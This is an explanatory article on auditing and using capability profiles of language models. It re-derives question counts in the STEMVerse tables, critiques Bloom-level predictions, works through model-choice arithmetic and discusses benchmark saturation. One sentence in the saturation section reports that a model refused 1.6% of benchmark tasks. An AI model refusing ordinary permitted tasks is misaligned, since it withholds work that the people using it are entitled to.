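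GPT-4o's ratings of how hard each question was predicted results better than the Bloom levels it assigned. On familiar tasks, adding the Bloom level to the difficulty rating raised the AUROC from 0.729 to 0.765, so the level contains some information that the rating does not. On unseen benchmarks, the gain was only 0.007. One possible reason is that the levels partly identify the kind of task. A program can learn that a model does badly on one benchmark's Analyze questions without learning anything about how it handles analysis elsewhere.

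The results also vary between models. On unseen benchmarks, Bloom levels scored 0.659 for GPT-4o but 0.502 for o1, which is no better than guessing. They scored between 0.49 and 0.50 for three of the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The difficulty rating still scored 0.672 for o1. For one of the DeepSeek-trained models, adding the Bloom level to the difficulty rating lowered the score from 0.703 to 0.670. The models for which the levels failed all write out long reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do.

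The predicted probabilities also became less trustworthy. If a program predicts a 70% chance of success for a group of questions, the model should get about 70% of them right. With Bloom levels, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.2 percentage points on familiar tasks and 9.5 points on unseen benchmarks, where the gap with ADeLe was 3.8 points. A program that always predicted the model's average accuracy would also have almost no gap on familiar tasks, so the 0.2-point gap is weak evidence of good prediction.

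Part of ADeLe's advantage over Bloom levels comes from having far more information, rather than from a better account of thinking. A Bloom level allows only six different predictions per model, while ADeLe's 18 ratings allow a huge number. Some of the ratings also have little to do with thinking. Using only three of these (how unusual the question is, how long it would take a person, and the chance that a guess fails), the program scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, more than with Bloom levels or the difficulty rating. It still scored 0.827 using only the remaining ratings, so those three are useful but not essential.

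The result also does not show that all 18 scales are needed. The researchers picked the six most useful inputs, which included logical reasoning, knowledge of formal science and the chance of guessing. These scored 0.811 on familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, they scored 0.742 and the full set scored 0.747. This fits the evidence that a few broad abilities account for most differences in performance, although the researchers chose the six using data from the same study.

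The random forests learn directly from a model's right and wrong answers, without using its ability profile, so their success shows that the labels are informative but not that the numbers in the profile are. *General Scales* also tests the profile itself, with a formula that needs no training. For each of the 18 scales, the formula subtracts the question's demand from the model's ability and converts the difference into a probability. It then averages these probabilities together with the chance of guessing correctly.

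The prediction depends on which kind of average is used. In the earlier example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which is too high for a question that demands much more than the model can do on one scale. The geometric average, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is more sensitive to the lowest number and gives 0.52. The best version in the study was a compromise between the two averages. Its AUROC was 0.757, well below the 0.838 of the trained program but above the 0.729 of a program trained on the difficulty rating. An ability profile can therefore help to predict individual answers, which a total score cannot do without some information about the questions.

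A question can still be correctly labelled as analysis even if it is no harder for models than a recall question, so Bloom levels remain useful for checking whether a benchmark covers more than recall. Poor labels may also explain part of the result, since experts often disagree about a question's level, and noise in the labels would weaken any prediction. The ADeLe team describes the original 1956 version of the levels, which has Synthesis and Evaluation at the top, rather than the 2001 revision.

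The comparison counts against using Bloom levels alone to explain why a model fails. It is weaker evidence about a grid of subjects and levels, because none of the alternatives to ADeLe combined Bloom levels with academic subjects. ADeLe itself includes five scales for different kinds of knowledge, which may account for some of its lead. A fair test of the grid would give the program each question's subject, Bloom level and difficulty rating, and check whether it predicts answers on unseen benchmarks better than it does with only the subject and difficulty rating.

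## Auditing a published profile: the STEMVerse tables

STEMVerse, the profile that Li and colleagues published in February 2026, is good to practise on because its appendix gives every score to two decimal places. The team used 20,374 questions, labelled by 27 subfields and Bloom's six levels, to test eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They tested two versions of each model, 16 in all. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions.

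The appendix gives accuracy by subfield and accuracy by level, but not for the crossed cells, such as organic chemistry at Analyze. Readers can therefore check only the margins, although the purpose of the grid is to separate gaps in knowledge from gaps in reasoning. Li and colleagues draw these main conclusions:

- Small models have patchy knowledge, and the make-up of the training data predicts success better than the number of parameters does.
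- Models are reliable at recall and other low levels but get much worse at the higher ones, in every discipline and at every size.
- In mathematics, models cope well with Apply questions and collapse at Analyze.
- Recall improves steadily with size, by about 10 points per step in the Qwen3 family, while understanding leaps from 60% to 90% between 8 and 14 billion parameters.
- Instruction tuning can damage complex reasoning. Li and colleagues call this the "Instruction-Tuning Paradox".

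### Recovering the number of questions

Judging these conclusions requires the number of questions behind each percentage, which the tables leave out. One can usually work it out from the percentages themselves, with a method based on the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). scrutiny's *GRIM*, a guide to software for checking published statistics, explains the idea. If a cell has 36 questions, the number of correct answers is a whole number from 0 to 36, so a model can score 47.22% (17 of 36) but not 47.50%. The usual test starts from a known sample size and asks whether a published figure is possible. Here one starts from the published figures and looks for the sample size:

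1. Take all 16 models' scores in one cell.
2. Try a number of questions, n. For each score, find the whole number of correct answers that comes closest, divide it by n and round to two decimals.
3. Keep n if this reproduces all 16 scores. Otherwise try the next number.
4. Add up the cells and compare the sum with any total that the researchers state.

The last step is needed because every multiple of the correct number of questions also fits the scores. A cell with 72 questions could produce all the scores that a cell with 36 could.

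By scrutiny's formula, a random percentage with two decimals fits a cell of n questions with probability n / 10,000 when n is below 10,000. A single score is therefore strong evidence about the size of a small cell but weak evidence about the size of a large one. At n = 3,034, 30% of random percentages would fit. The chance that 16 unrelated percentages would all fit that n is about one in 200 million, so the number of questions in even a large cell can be recovered when enough models took the test.

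The table shows the inferred counts. Every model scores 0% in the three cells marked "0?". Any number of questions would fit those scores, but the cells are probably empty.

| | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 57 | 604 | 140 | 165 |
| Understand | 0? | 36 | 30 | 13 |
| Apply | 3,034 | 101 | 2,048 | 1,003 |
| Analyze | 2,886 | 892 | 1,513 | 1,064 |
| Evaluate | 15 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
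| Create | 8 | 1 | 0? | 0? |
| Sum of levels | 6,000 | 1,652 | 3,747 | 2,255 |
| Sum of subfields | 8,094 | 1,652 | 5,585 | 5,043 |

The same method gives the subfield counts from the other set of tables. Their four sums total exactly 20,374, the stated size of the pool, which is strong evidence that the counts are right.

Apply and Analyze account for 92% of the questions in the level tables. Across all four disciplines, Understand has 79 questions, Evaluate has 59 and Create has nine. In biology, Remember has six times as many questions as Apply, although Li and colleagues describe Apply and Analyze as the largest levels in every discipline.

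The subfields are just as uneven. Algebra and geometry has 2,939 questions, while analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus, has three, and interdisciplinary mathematics has one. Another 7,130 questions, 35% of the pool, are under "Others" and belong to none of the 27 subfields. Without them, the full grid would average at most 82 questions per cell, not the 126 calculated earlier from the whole pool.

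Once the counts are known, the usual GRIM test also shows that seven of the 880 percentages in the tables are impossible, all of them physics scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its astrophysics score, for instance, is 22.58%, but that cell has 100 questions, so the score should be a whole-number percentage, as it is for every other model. Perhaps this model's run was incomplete, or someone combined results from two runs. The seven figures are close to those of similar models, so they would not stand out in a chart.

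### Checking that the two margins match

Every question should have one subfield and one level, so a model's correct answers should add up to the same number along either axis. In biology they do. Llama3.2-3B, the smallest Llama model, got 444 questions right by either count:

- By level: 105 + 17 + 9 + 301 + 12 + 0 = 444
- By subfield, with "Others" last: 15 + 108 + 11 + 53 + 9 + 119 + 63 + 62 + 4 = 444

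The two sums also agree for the other 15 models, which would be very unlikely if the inferred counts were wrong.

In physics, the subfield and level tables disagree. The same model got 1,919 of 5,585 questions right (34.4%) in the subfield table, but 592 of 3,747 (15.8%) in the level table. The level table must be missing 1,838 questions, of which the model answered 1,327 (72%) correctly.

Most of the missing questions are probably among the 1,912 physics questions in "Others", where the model scored 70%, compared with 16% on the named subfields. The likely source is PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical common sense. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "Physical Interaction"*, each PIQA question offers two solutions to a practical problem, such as applying eyeshadow with a cotton swab or with a toothpick. The answers to its test set are not public, so researchers commonly use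 the validation set, which has exactly 1,838 questions. If PIQA accounts for all the missing questions, the Create cell in physics is empty.

This affects any overall physics score. Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA but about 10% on a question with ten options. About 70% of Llama3.2-3B's correct answers in physics are under "Others", so its physics total reflects common sense about household objects far more than mechanics or electrodynamics.

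The level table is also missing 2,788 chemistry questions. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,442 of them correctly, or 51.7%. *MegaScience* (2025), a study of training data for scientific reasoning, reports that this model scored 51.9% on a chemistry benchmark called ChemBench. Li and colleagues followed that study's prompting method, and the close match suggests that the missing questions come from ChemBench. Their bibliography lists a "Chembench", but the entry is for an unrelated software tool from 2010. The same subtraction gives the model 81.2% on the missing physics questions, a less exact match to the 86.7% that *MegaScience* reports for PIQA.

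The mathematics level table leaves out 2,094 questions and covers exactly 6,000, a round number that could mean the analysis stopped at a preset limit. The source of the missing questions is unclear, but the mismatch can be confirmed from the scores without exact counts. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 49.6% overall according to the subfield table. In the level table it scored 45.8% at Apply and 40.6% at Analyze, and the other levels have far too few questions to raise the average to 49.6%.

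The level tables leave out 6,720 questions in total, a third of the pool. Li and colleagues say they gave every question both labels, so the results may be missing rather than the labels. Either way, except in biology, the level scores cover a different and generally harder set of questions than the subfield scores do, so physics scores from the two kinds of table are not comparable.

### Instruction tuning

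The Instruction-Tuning Paradox is based mainly on the scores for analysis questions, where the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 66.7% and the Instruct version scored 33.3%. There were only three such questions. The base version answered two correctly and the Instruct version answered one, a difference of one question.

The larger cells give better evidence, and some of it supports the claim. In algebra and geometry, the base version answered 1,530 of 2,939 questions correctly and the Instruct version 1,368. The gap is 5.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points even when treating the two scores as independent. The base version was also ahead in differential equations (375 to 329 of 682) and, more narrowly, in statistics and computational mathematics. But the Instruct version answered 145 more of the 2,315 mathematics questions under "Others" correctly, offsetting about 60% of the 237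 it lost elsewhere. It was also slightly ahead in biology (871 correct answers to 849).

The pattern does not hold for most of the other models. The table shows overall accuracy in mathematics, calculated from the subfield counts. The last column gives the Instruct version's average on three mathematics benchmarks in *MegaScience*, where available.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change (points) | Instruct in *MegaScience* |
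|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 38.1% | +25.6 | – |
| Llama3.1-8B | 26.8% | 43.9% | +17.1 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 55.4% | +15.5 | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.2% | 46.4% | −6.8 | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.7% | 64.2% | +9.5 | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3% | 67.0% | +6.7 | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.4% | 56.2% | −1.1 | 86.9% |

Five of the eight models did better after instruction tuning, most of them by a wide margin. But in the analysis cell, which has only three questions, the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also beat the tuned versions, with two correct answers to one. Someone who looked only at that cell would see the paradox in all three Qwen3 models, although two of them improved greatly in mathematics as a whole.

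The three exceptions also look suspicious, because each of these Instruct models scored lower than a smaller one from the same family. Qwen3-14B-Instruct is 11 points behind Qwen3-8B-Instruct in STEMVerse but 3 points ahead in *MegaScience*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 9 points behind the 3B version in STEMVerse but 11 points ahead in *MegaScience*. The two studies used different questions, but that seems unlikely to reverse the order so sharply.

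A more likely explanation is that the marking script failed to recognise some of the Instruct models' answers. *MegaScience* warns that many science evaluations recognise answers in only one format and mark any others wrong. An example in the STEMVerse appendix shows how this could happen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives its final answer to a biology question, continues as if someone had replied, then goes through all the options again and gives a final answer a second time. In biology, this model answered only three of 101 Apply questions correctly, fewer than the ten or so expected from random guessing among ten options. Its base version answered 26 correctly.

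This explanation is not proven, and instruction tuning may have harmed some models' reasoning. Li and colleagues could test this by counting the responses from which the script extracted no answer and having a person mark a sample of the rest. Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning helps. *SuperGPQA*, which supplied some of the STEMVerse questions, reports higher scores for the instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3 (47.4% against 32.1% for the base version) and Qwen2.5-72B (40.8% against 34.3%). The STEMVerse tables support only the narrower claim that Qwen3-14B did worse in several branches of mathematics after instruction tuning, under this particular prompting and marking.

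### The leap in understanding

The reported jump from 60% to 90% matches the Qwen3 base models' scores on chemistry questions at the Understand level. Of the 13 questions in that cell, the 8B model got 8 right and the 14B model got 12. The Wilson intervals, 36% to 82% and 67% to 99%, overlap. Even if the 14B model got every question right that the 8B model did, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.

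The other disciplines do not show the same leap.

| Correct at Understand | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (13 questions) | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Biology (36 questions) | 23 | 25 | 24 |
| Physics (30 questions) | 3 | 25 | 26 |
| Total (79 questions) | 35 | 58 | 62 |

In total, nearly all the improvement comes between 4B and 8B, where Li and colleagues report almost none. But that improvement depends on the 4B model getting only three physics answers right. Its Instruct version got 26 right and no other model got fewer than 13, so the low score also looks like a problem with the answer format, not with understanding. The tables therefore give no real support to the claim that understanding needs a minimum number of parameters.

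The claim about recall is better supported. At the Remember level, the Qwen3 base models improved with each increase in size in all four disciplines. Gains averaged about 5 points per step, half the reported 10, and ranged from 2 to 11. The Instruct versions improved in the three sciences but declined slightly in mathematics, from 86% to 81% and then 79%. With 57 questions, that decline could easily be due to chance.

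### Do scores fall at higher levels?

Li and colleagues conclude that performance drops at higher levels across all disciplines and model sizes, but elsewhere they describe a peak at Understand and a dip at Apply. Only Apply and Analyze have enough questions for a useful comparison in every discipline. The table shows the average score of the 16 models.

| | Remember | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|
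| Mathematics | 63.7% | 58.0% | 33.9% |
| Biology | 28.7% | 22.2% | 48.4% |
| Physics | 33.9% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| Chemistry | 31.2% | 17.0% | 25.3% |

All 16 models scored lower at Analyze than at Apply in mathematics, but higher in biology, physics and chemistry. The stated decline therefore does not occur between these two levels in three of the four disciplines. In biology, every model also scored higher at Analyze than at Remember.

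Most models do peak at Understand in physics and chemistry, but this result is based on 43 questions. In biology, 11 of the 16 models scored higher at Evaluate, which had 18 questions, than at Understand. In mathematics, every model scored 0% at Understand, almost certainly because there were no such questions. An empty cell should be left blank, because plotting it as zero makes it look like total failure. The same applies to Create in physics, where all 16 models scored 0%. Li and colleagues cite Llama3.1-8B's score there as an example of weakness at the highest levels.

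The drop from Apply to Analyze in mathematics is reliable as a description of the scores, because it appears in every model and both cells have around 3,000 questions. But it may have little to do with analysis. The pool combines school word problems with competition problems, and a labeller would probably put most of the easy problems at Apply. The gap could then come mainly from differences in difficulty between the sources, as in the earlier examples of pooling.

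The opposite result in the sciences may have a similar cause. *SuperGPQA* reports that its science questions have 9.7 options on average and that 66% of them require calculation. If most calculation questions were labelled Apply, and Analyze contains more four-option questions from other benchmarks, guessing alone would favour Analyze by up to 15 points. That is more than the difference between the two levels in physics or chemistry, but less than the 26-point difference in biology. Checking this would require the number of questions from each source at each level, which the tables do not give.

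### Claims about subjects

Qwen3-14B-Instruct has the highest score outright in only seven of the 27 subfields and ties for first in two more, though Li and colleagues describe it as dominant in the vast majority of disciplines. One of the ties is in neuroscience and psychology, which they give as an example of its dominance. It and two other models each answered 21 of the 36 questions there correctly. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Instruct answered 870 more questions correctly than Qwen3-14B-Instruct.

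STEMVerse also points out that no model below 14 billion parameters passed 38% in physical chemistry. The best of those models, Qwen3-4B, answered 38 of 102 questions correctly and the best 14B model answered 41, a difference too small to indicate a threshold.

The evidence that training data matters more than size comes from inorganic chemistry, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.1% and the slightly larger Llama3.1-8B scored 21.4%. That is 87 correct answers against 74, out of 346, a difference within the margin of error. Comparing the same two models on more questions gives a mixed result. Qwen was far ahead in mathematics (53% to 27%) and moderately ahead in biology (41% to 36%), but Llama was slightly ahead in the named subfields of physics (19.6% to 18.6%).

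The lead in mathematics is much too large to be chance, so it supports the finding that a slightly smaller model can beat a larger one from another family. The explanation for the lead has weaker support. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are almost the same size, so comparing them is a poor test of whether size matters. The two families also differ in more than their training data, and Li and colleagues did not vary the data while keeping everything else the same.

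STEMVerse's example of patchy knowledge in a small model contains a slip. The paper says that Llama3.2-3B's scores fluctuate "particularly in biology" but contrasts 16.7% in classical mechanics with 27.0% in genetics. Classical mechanics is part of physics, whose questions come from a partly different mix of sources than biology questions.

### Reading the examples

Li and colleagues also print worked examples to show how the models fail. The most important is the earlier question about which fundamental force can never be described by a pure gauge theory, for which the keyed answer is the weak nuclear force. In the printed solution, Qwen3-14B's reasoning and final answer both point to gravity, yet Li and colleagues say that it correctly identified gravity as the exception and then chose an answer that contradicted its own argument. The model's answer differs from the key, perhaps because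 it ignored the condition in the question that the force must matter at nuclear scales. This is a mistake in reading the question or in physics, rather than the breakdown in logic that the example is supposed to show.

Another example is a question about how many ways a C₆₀ molecule, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, can vibrate. The rule for such molecules is 3N − 6, where N is the number of atoms, so the answer is 174. Llama3.2-3B answered 180, or 3N. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to apply knowledge, since the model knew the number of atoms. It might equally be a gap in knowledge, because the solution doesn't show that the model knew to subtract six. To distinguish the two, one could ask the model for the rule, then have it calculate the answer with the rule in the prompt.

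In the example of successful recall, Qwen3-14B chose the right formula for the electric and magnetic potentials of a moving charge, and Li and colleagues praise the accuracy of its memory. But the version the model wrote out is wrong, because it leaves the distance out of the magnetic potential. The question gave four options, so the model needed only to recognise the correct formula.

### A checklist for other profiles

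Finding most of these problems took only the published tables and some arithmetic. The same checks work on other profiles, and the first six can be done without access to the questions.

1. Write the number of questions next to every percentage. If the researchers do not give it, recover it from the scores of several models and mark it as inferred.
2. Look for cells where every model scores 0%, and find out whether they contain any questions.
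3. Add up the correct answers along each axis, for every model. If the sums differ, find out which questions are missing before comparing the axes.
4. Look for percentages that no whole number of correct answers could produce. If several belong to the same model, ask whether its run was complete.
5. Turn each headline figure back into counts, then look for the same effect in the largest cells and in all the models.
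6. Compare the results with other published scores for the same models. If a model does much worse than a smaller one from its own family, suspect the prompt or the marking script.
7. Compare each cell's score with what guessing would earn, which requires the number of answer options.
8. Count the questions from each source benchmark in every cell, including "Others".
9. Read the worked examples together with the answer key, and check that each response really contains the mistake that the researchers describe.
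10. Ask for the result on every question. Without it, one can't recover the crossed cells, make paired comparisons or test whether the labels add anything to the total score.

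## Using a profile to compare and choose models

A single score is enough for someone who mostly wants to know whether new models do better than old ones, and it is simpler and more precise than a profile. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, all of which people find easy. A question counted as solved if the model got it right in at least one of three tries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of all the questions, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, and 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, with a margin of 7.6 points. (The category sizes here and below follow from the published percentages.) Labelling errors also don't affect the total, whereas a profile can change from one year to the next just because a newer model relabelled the questions.

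A developer looking for weaknesses needs the profile. The eight models' totals ranged from 24.0% to 65.6%, but none of them solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These questions make up less than 5% of the benchmark, so even perfect counting would raise GPT-6 Astra's total by only 3.3 points. A developer who looked only at the total would have little reason to work on counting. Su and colleagues add that a low score does not show whether more training data would help. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on more data and test it on questions kept out of the training data.

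Someone choosing a model needs to know each model's cell scores and how much of their own work falls into each cell.

### Finding the break-even point

Suppose model A scores 80% on recall and 50% on analysis, and model B scores 70% and 65%. The total is a weighted average of the cell scores, so which model scores higher overall depends on the mix of questions.

| Share of recall | Model A | Model B |
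|---|---|---|
| 70% (the benchmark) | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| 60% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 40% (the user's work) | 62.0% | 67.0% |

The benchmark ranks A first, but this user should choose B. The two models break even at

recall share = B's lead on analysis / (A's lead on recall + B's lead on analysis) = 15 / (10 + 15) = 60%

A is the better choice only if recall makes up more than 60% of the work. If one model led in both cells, it would be the better choice for any mix of the two.

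Users can estimate their own mix by labelling a sample of past requests with the benchmark's definitions. If 20 of 50 requests are recall, the 95% interval for the share is 28% to 54%. The whole interval is below the 60% break-even point, so 50 requests are enough to show which side of it this user is on. The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong analysis does twice as much damage as a wrong fact, B's lead on analysis counts double and the break-even point rises to 30 / (10 + 30), or 75%. Even a user with 70% recall would then do better with B.

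The cell scores are uncertain as well. If w is the share of recall, A's overall lead is 10w − 15(1 − w) points, and its standard error is

√(w² × SE_recall² + (1 − w)² × SE_analysis²)

Each SE is the standard error of the difference between the two models in that cell. With 100 questions per cell, the standard errors are 6.1 and 6.9 points. At a recall share of 40%, B leads by 5 points with a margin of error of 9.4 points, so the choice is undecided. The table shows the range of recall shares for which the choice remains undecided.

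| Questions per cell | B clearly better | Undecided | A clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 12% | 12% to 100% | never |
| 400 | below 41% | 41% to 80% | above 80% |
| 1,600 | below 51% | 51% to 69% | above 69% |

These figures treat the two models' scores as independent. Comparing the models' answers question by question would usually narrow the undecided range. One model can still be the better guess within that range, as B is at 40% recall, but a lower price or a short trial on the user's own tasks could reasonably decide the choice.

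The same calculation works on published scores. In Su and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra has the highest total score, but Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max is better at reading text in images.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Difference (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text (1,318 questions) | 58.0% | 62.7% | −4.7 | 3.7 |
| Everything else (1,558 questions) | 72.1% | 64.9% | +7.2 | 3.3 |
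| Total (2,876 questions) | 65.6% | 63.9% | +1.7 | 2.5 |

The total scores are too close to show which model is better, although each model is clearly ahead in one part. The models do equally well when reading text makes up about 61% of the work, and neither is clearly better when that share is between about 40% and 88%. Someone who mainly wants to transcribe scanned documents has a reason to prefer Qwen that the leaderboard does not show.

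Part of the difference in scores may come from the input, because GPT-6 Astra received the images at their original size and Qwen received resized ones. The scores also give credit for one success in three tries, but someone who transcribes each page once needs to know how often the first try is right.

### Model size, reasoning and vision

Splitting the scores can also change what researchers conclude about why models differ. The ADeLe study tested 15 models from three groups:

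- six from OpenAI, from the early Babbage-002 to o1;
- five Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters;
- four small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports in its supplement that the Llama model with 405 billion parameters answered 68.3% of the questions correctly, and the Qwen model with 14 billion answered 69.8%. By total score, the Qwen model is just as good, though it is about 29 times smaller.

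*General Scales* reports that, in its ability profiles, knowledge scores mostly follow model size and are lower in the small models trained on R1's output. Models that reason step by step before answering score higher in logic and quantitative reasoning. They are also better at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people think, and this holds even for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one can therefore reach the same total with different strengths, and the large one is the better choice for a user who needs obscure facts. The benefit of size is limited, though, since the two largest Llama models differed little in ability.

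The reasoning models also differ from the others in their training, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning itself. A cleaner test gives the same model more or less time to reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its study of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its benchmark has 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. There are 136 families of tasks, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original, and at least one earlier model had failed each task. Every model tried every task six times.

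The main score estimates how often a model would get all four tasks in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, this score fell from 80.5% at high reasoning effort to 63.1% at low effort. It fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. The overall scores alone don't show that more reasoning hardly helps this model with images. Another model, Gemini 4 Neon, did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

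Kelly and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. This figure describes a pool of errors, and several things affect what one can conclude from it:

- Images appear in 58% of the tasks, so vision would account for a large share of the errors even if it were no harder than anything else.
- The two weakest models produced about a third of the wrong answers, and the nine best models together produced about a fifth.
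- A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes after reading one wrong answer for each failed task. A second model chose the same cause 84% of the time, but people only spot-checked the labels.

Category scores are better evidence about individual models. Vision is the lowest-scoring category for most of the leading models, but not for the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 90.2% in vision and 88.9% in reasoning and language. The 88.9% score comes from only 18 families and has an interval of 72% to 100%, so there is no good evidence that the model is weaker in either category.

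People showed the opposite pattern to the models. On the original tasks considered for the benchmark, they were most accurate in vision (84%) and least accurate in mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%). Developers therefore can't find a model's weak spots by asking what people find difficult.

### Averages of three to five tasks

Splitting can also produce rankings based on very little data. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEMBench, a set of 12 research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. In one problem, the model must recover properties of the Sun's atmosphere from polarised light. Each model works offline for up to an hour, writes and runs its own code, and gets a score from 0 to 1 on a measure that researchers in the field already use. Eight models tried each problem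 three times. The table shows the results for three of them.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems won, out of 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Particle physics average (4 problems) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Astrophysics average (3 problems) | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Neuroscience average (5 problems) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Opus 5 won five problems but didn't lead any field, while DeepSeek led particle physics without winning any problem. This can happen because a win counts the same whatever the margin, but one failure can pull down a field's average over four problems.

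The particle physics ranking is fragile. In the search for signs of new physics, Opus 5 averaged 0.53 over its three runs, but its best run scored 0.93. If its weakest run had matched its best, its average for the field would have been at least about 0.60, level with DeepSeek's. The averages also combine measures with different ranges. A published expert method scores 0.88 at recognising jets of particles from top quarks but 0.22 at flagging unusual collisions, so differences on the first problem tend to affect the average more.

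Avanesyan and colleagues estimate that differences between problems account for 60.5% of the variation in scores, and differences in the models' overall strength for 11.5%. The remaining 28% includes the strengths and weaknesses that a profile is supposed to reveal, but also chance variation, because there were only three runs. They say that stable rankings will require more runs and confidence intervals. Gemini's lead on the three astrophysics problems is wide enough to take seriously, but three problems are too few to represent astrophysics.

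### When scores approach 100%

If the best models get nearly everything right in every cell, their profiles become flat and no longer help anyone choose between them. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a saturated benchmark as one where the top models are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that any model has reached. They measured the first part of this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

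saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

A gap of half a standard error gives an index of 0.78, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. The team calls an index of 0.7 or more high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks had one.

That count depends heavily on how the team calculated the standard errors. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, so one with 10,000 questions was treated like one with 100. If the first and fifth models on such a benchmark scored 90% and 85%, the index would be 0.32, even though a five-point gap on 10,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance. When the team used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The formula also partly explains why larger benchmarks came out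 as less saturated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Saturation affects a profile sooner than a total score, because each cell has fewer questions. In a cell of 100, scores of 97% and 99% differ by two questions. Wrong answer keys can also keep a model below 100% even if it answers every question correctly. Such a model would score about 84% with the share of faulty keys that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found in physics.

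A flat profile may mean that the models have mastered the material. The benchmark's builder can check this by adding harder questions with the same labels. The builder should report scores on these questions separately, since otherwise a cell's score could drop just because its questions became harder.

Another option is to keep the questions and require consistent success. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each answer right, and the chances are independent, it will get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. Small differences in accuracy therefore become large ones. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer score. (Actual scores are higher than the independent calculation suggests, because a model's failures tend to fall on the same few tasks.)

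Stricter scoring widens the gaps between models, but the margins of error also grow, so it distinguishes models less precisely than the wider gaps suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra led the second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol by 0.5 points on single tries, with a margin of about 2.1. On the stricter score it led by 5.5 points, with a margin of about 6.7, so the order of the top two is still uncertain. A strict score is also sensitive to failures that have little to do with ability. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. Consistency scores also saturate, and GPT-6.2 Astra already reaches 98.3% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

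### What is known about 2026 models

Much of the evidence about profiles comes from small or old models. STEMVerse, the source of the subject and Bloom scores in the previous section, tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters. The newest models in the ADeLe study date from January 2025. Microsoft says that GPT-5 also shows gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting what a user wants, but gives no figures in its summary. The evidence linking size to knowledge comes mainly from the Llama and Qwen models, because *General Scales* lists no sizes for GPT-4o or o1. The link may well hold for the leading models of 2026, but the study cannot show that it does.

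The three newer studies are narrower. They show that strong models are still uneven, that the best model can depend on the category, and that extra reasoning can help much more with symbols and text than with images. None of them uses Bloom's levels, so they don't show whether a current model that recalls chemistry well is worse at applying or analysing it.

### How to report a profile

Every score needs an interval and a count of the units it averages, such as questions or families of tasks. Kelly and colleagues print 72, the number of tasks, above their reasoning and language scores, but those scores are averages over 18 families. Their intervals are correct because they resampled whole families, but a reader who calculated an interval from the 72 would get one about half as wide as it should be.

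Publishing the questions, labels, sources and every model's answers lets other people check a profile without working backwards from the percentages, as they have to with STEMVerse. But published questions can end up in training data. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 tasks and kept the rest private. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks take longer to saturate, but only four of their 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions private. A benchmark builder who does so can still publish each question's identifying number and labels, and whether each model answered it correctly.

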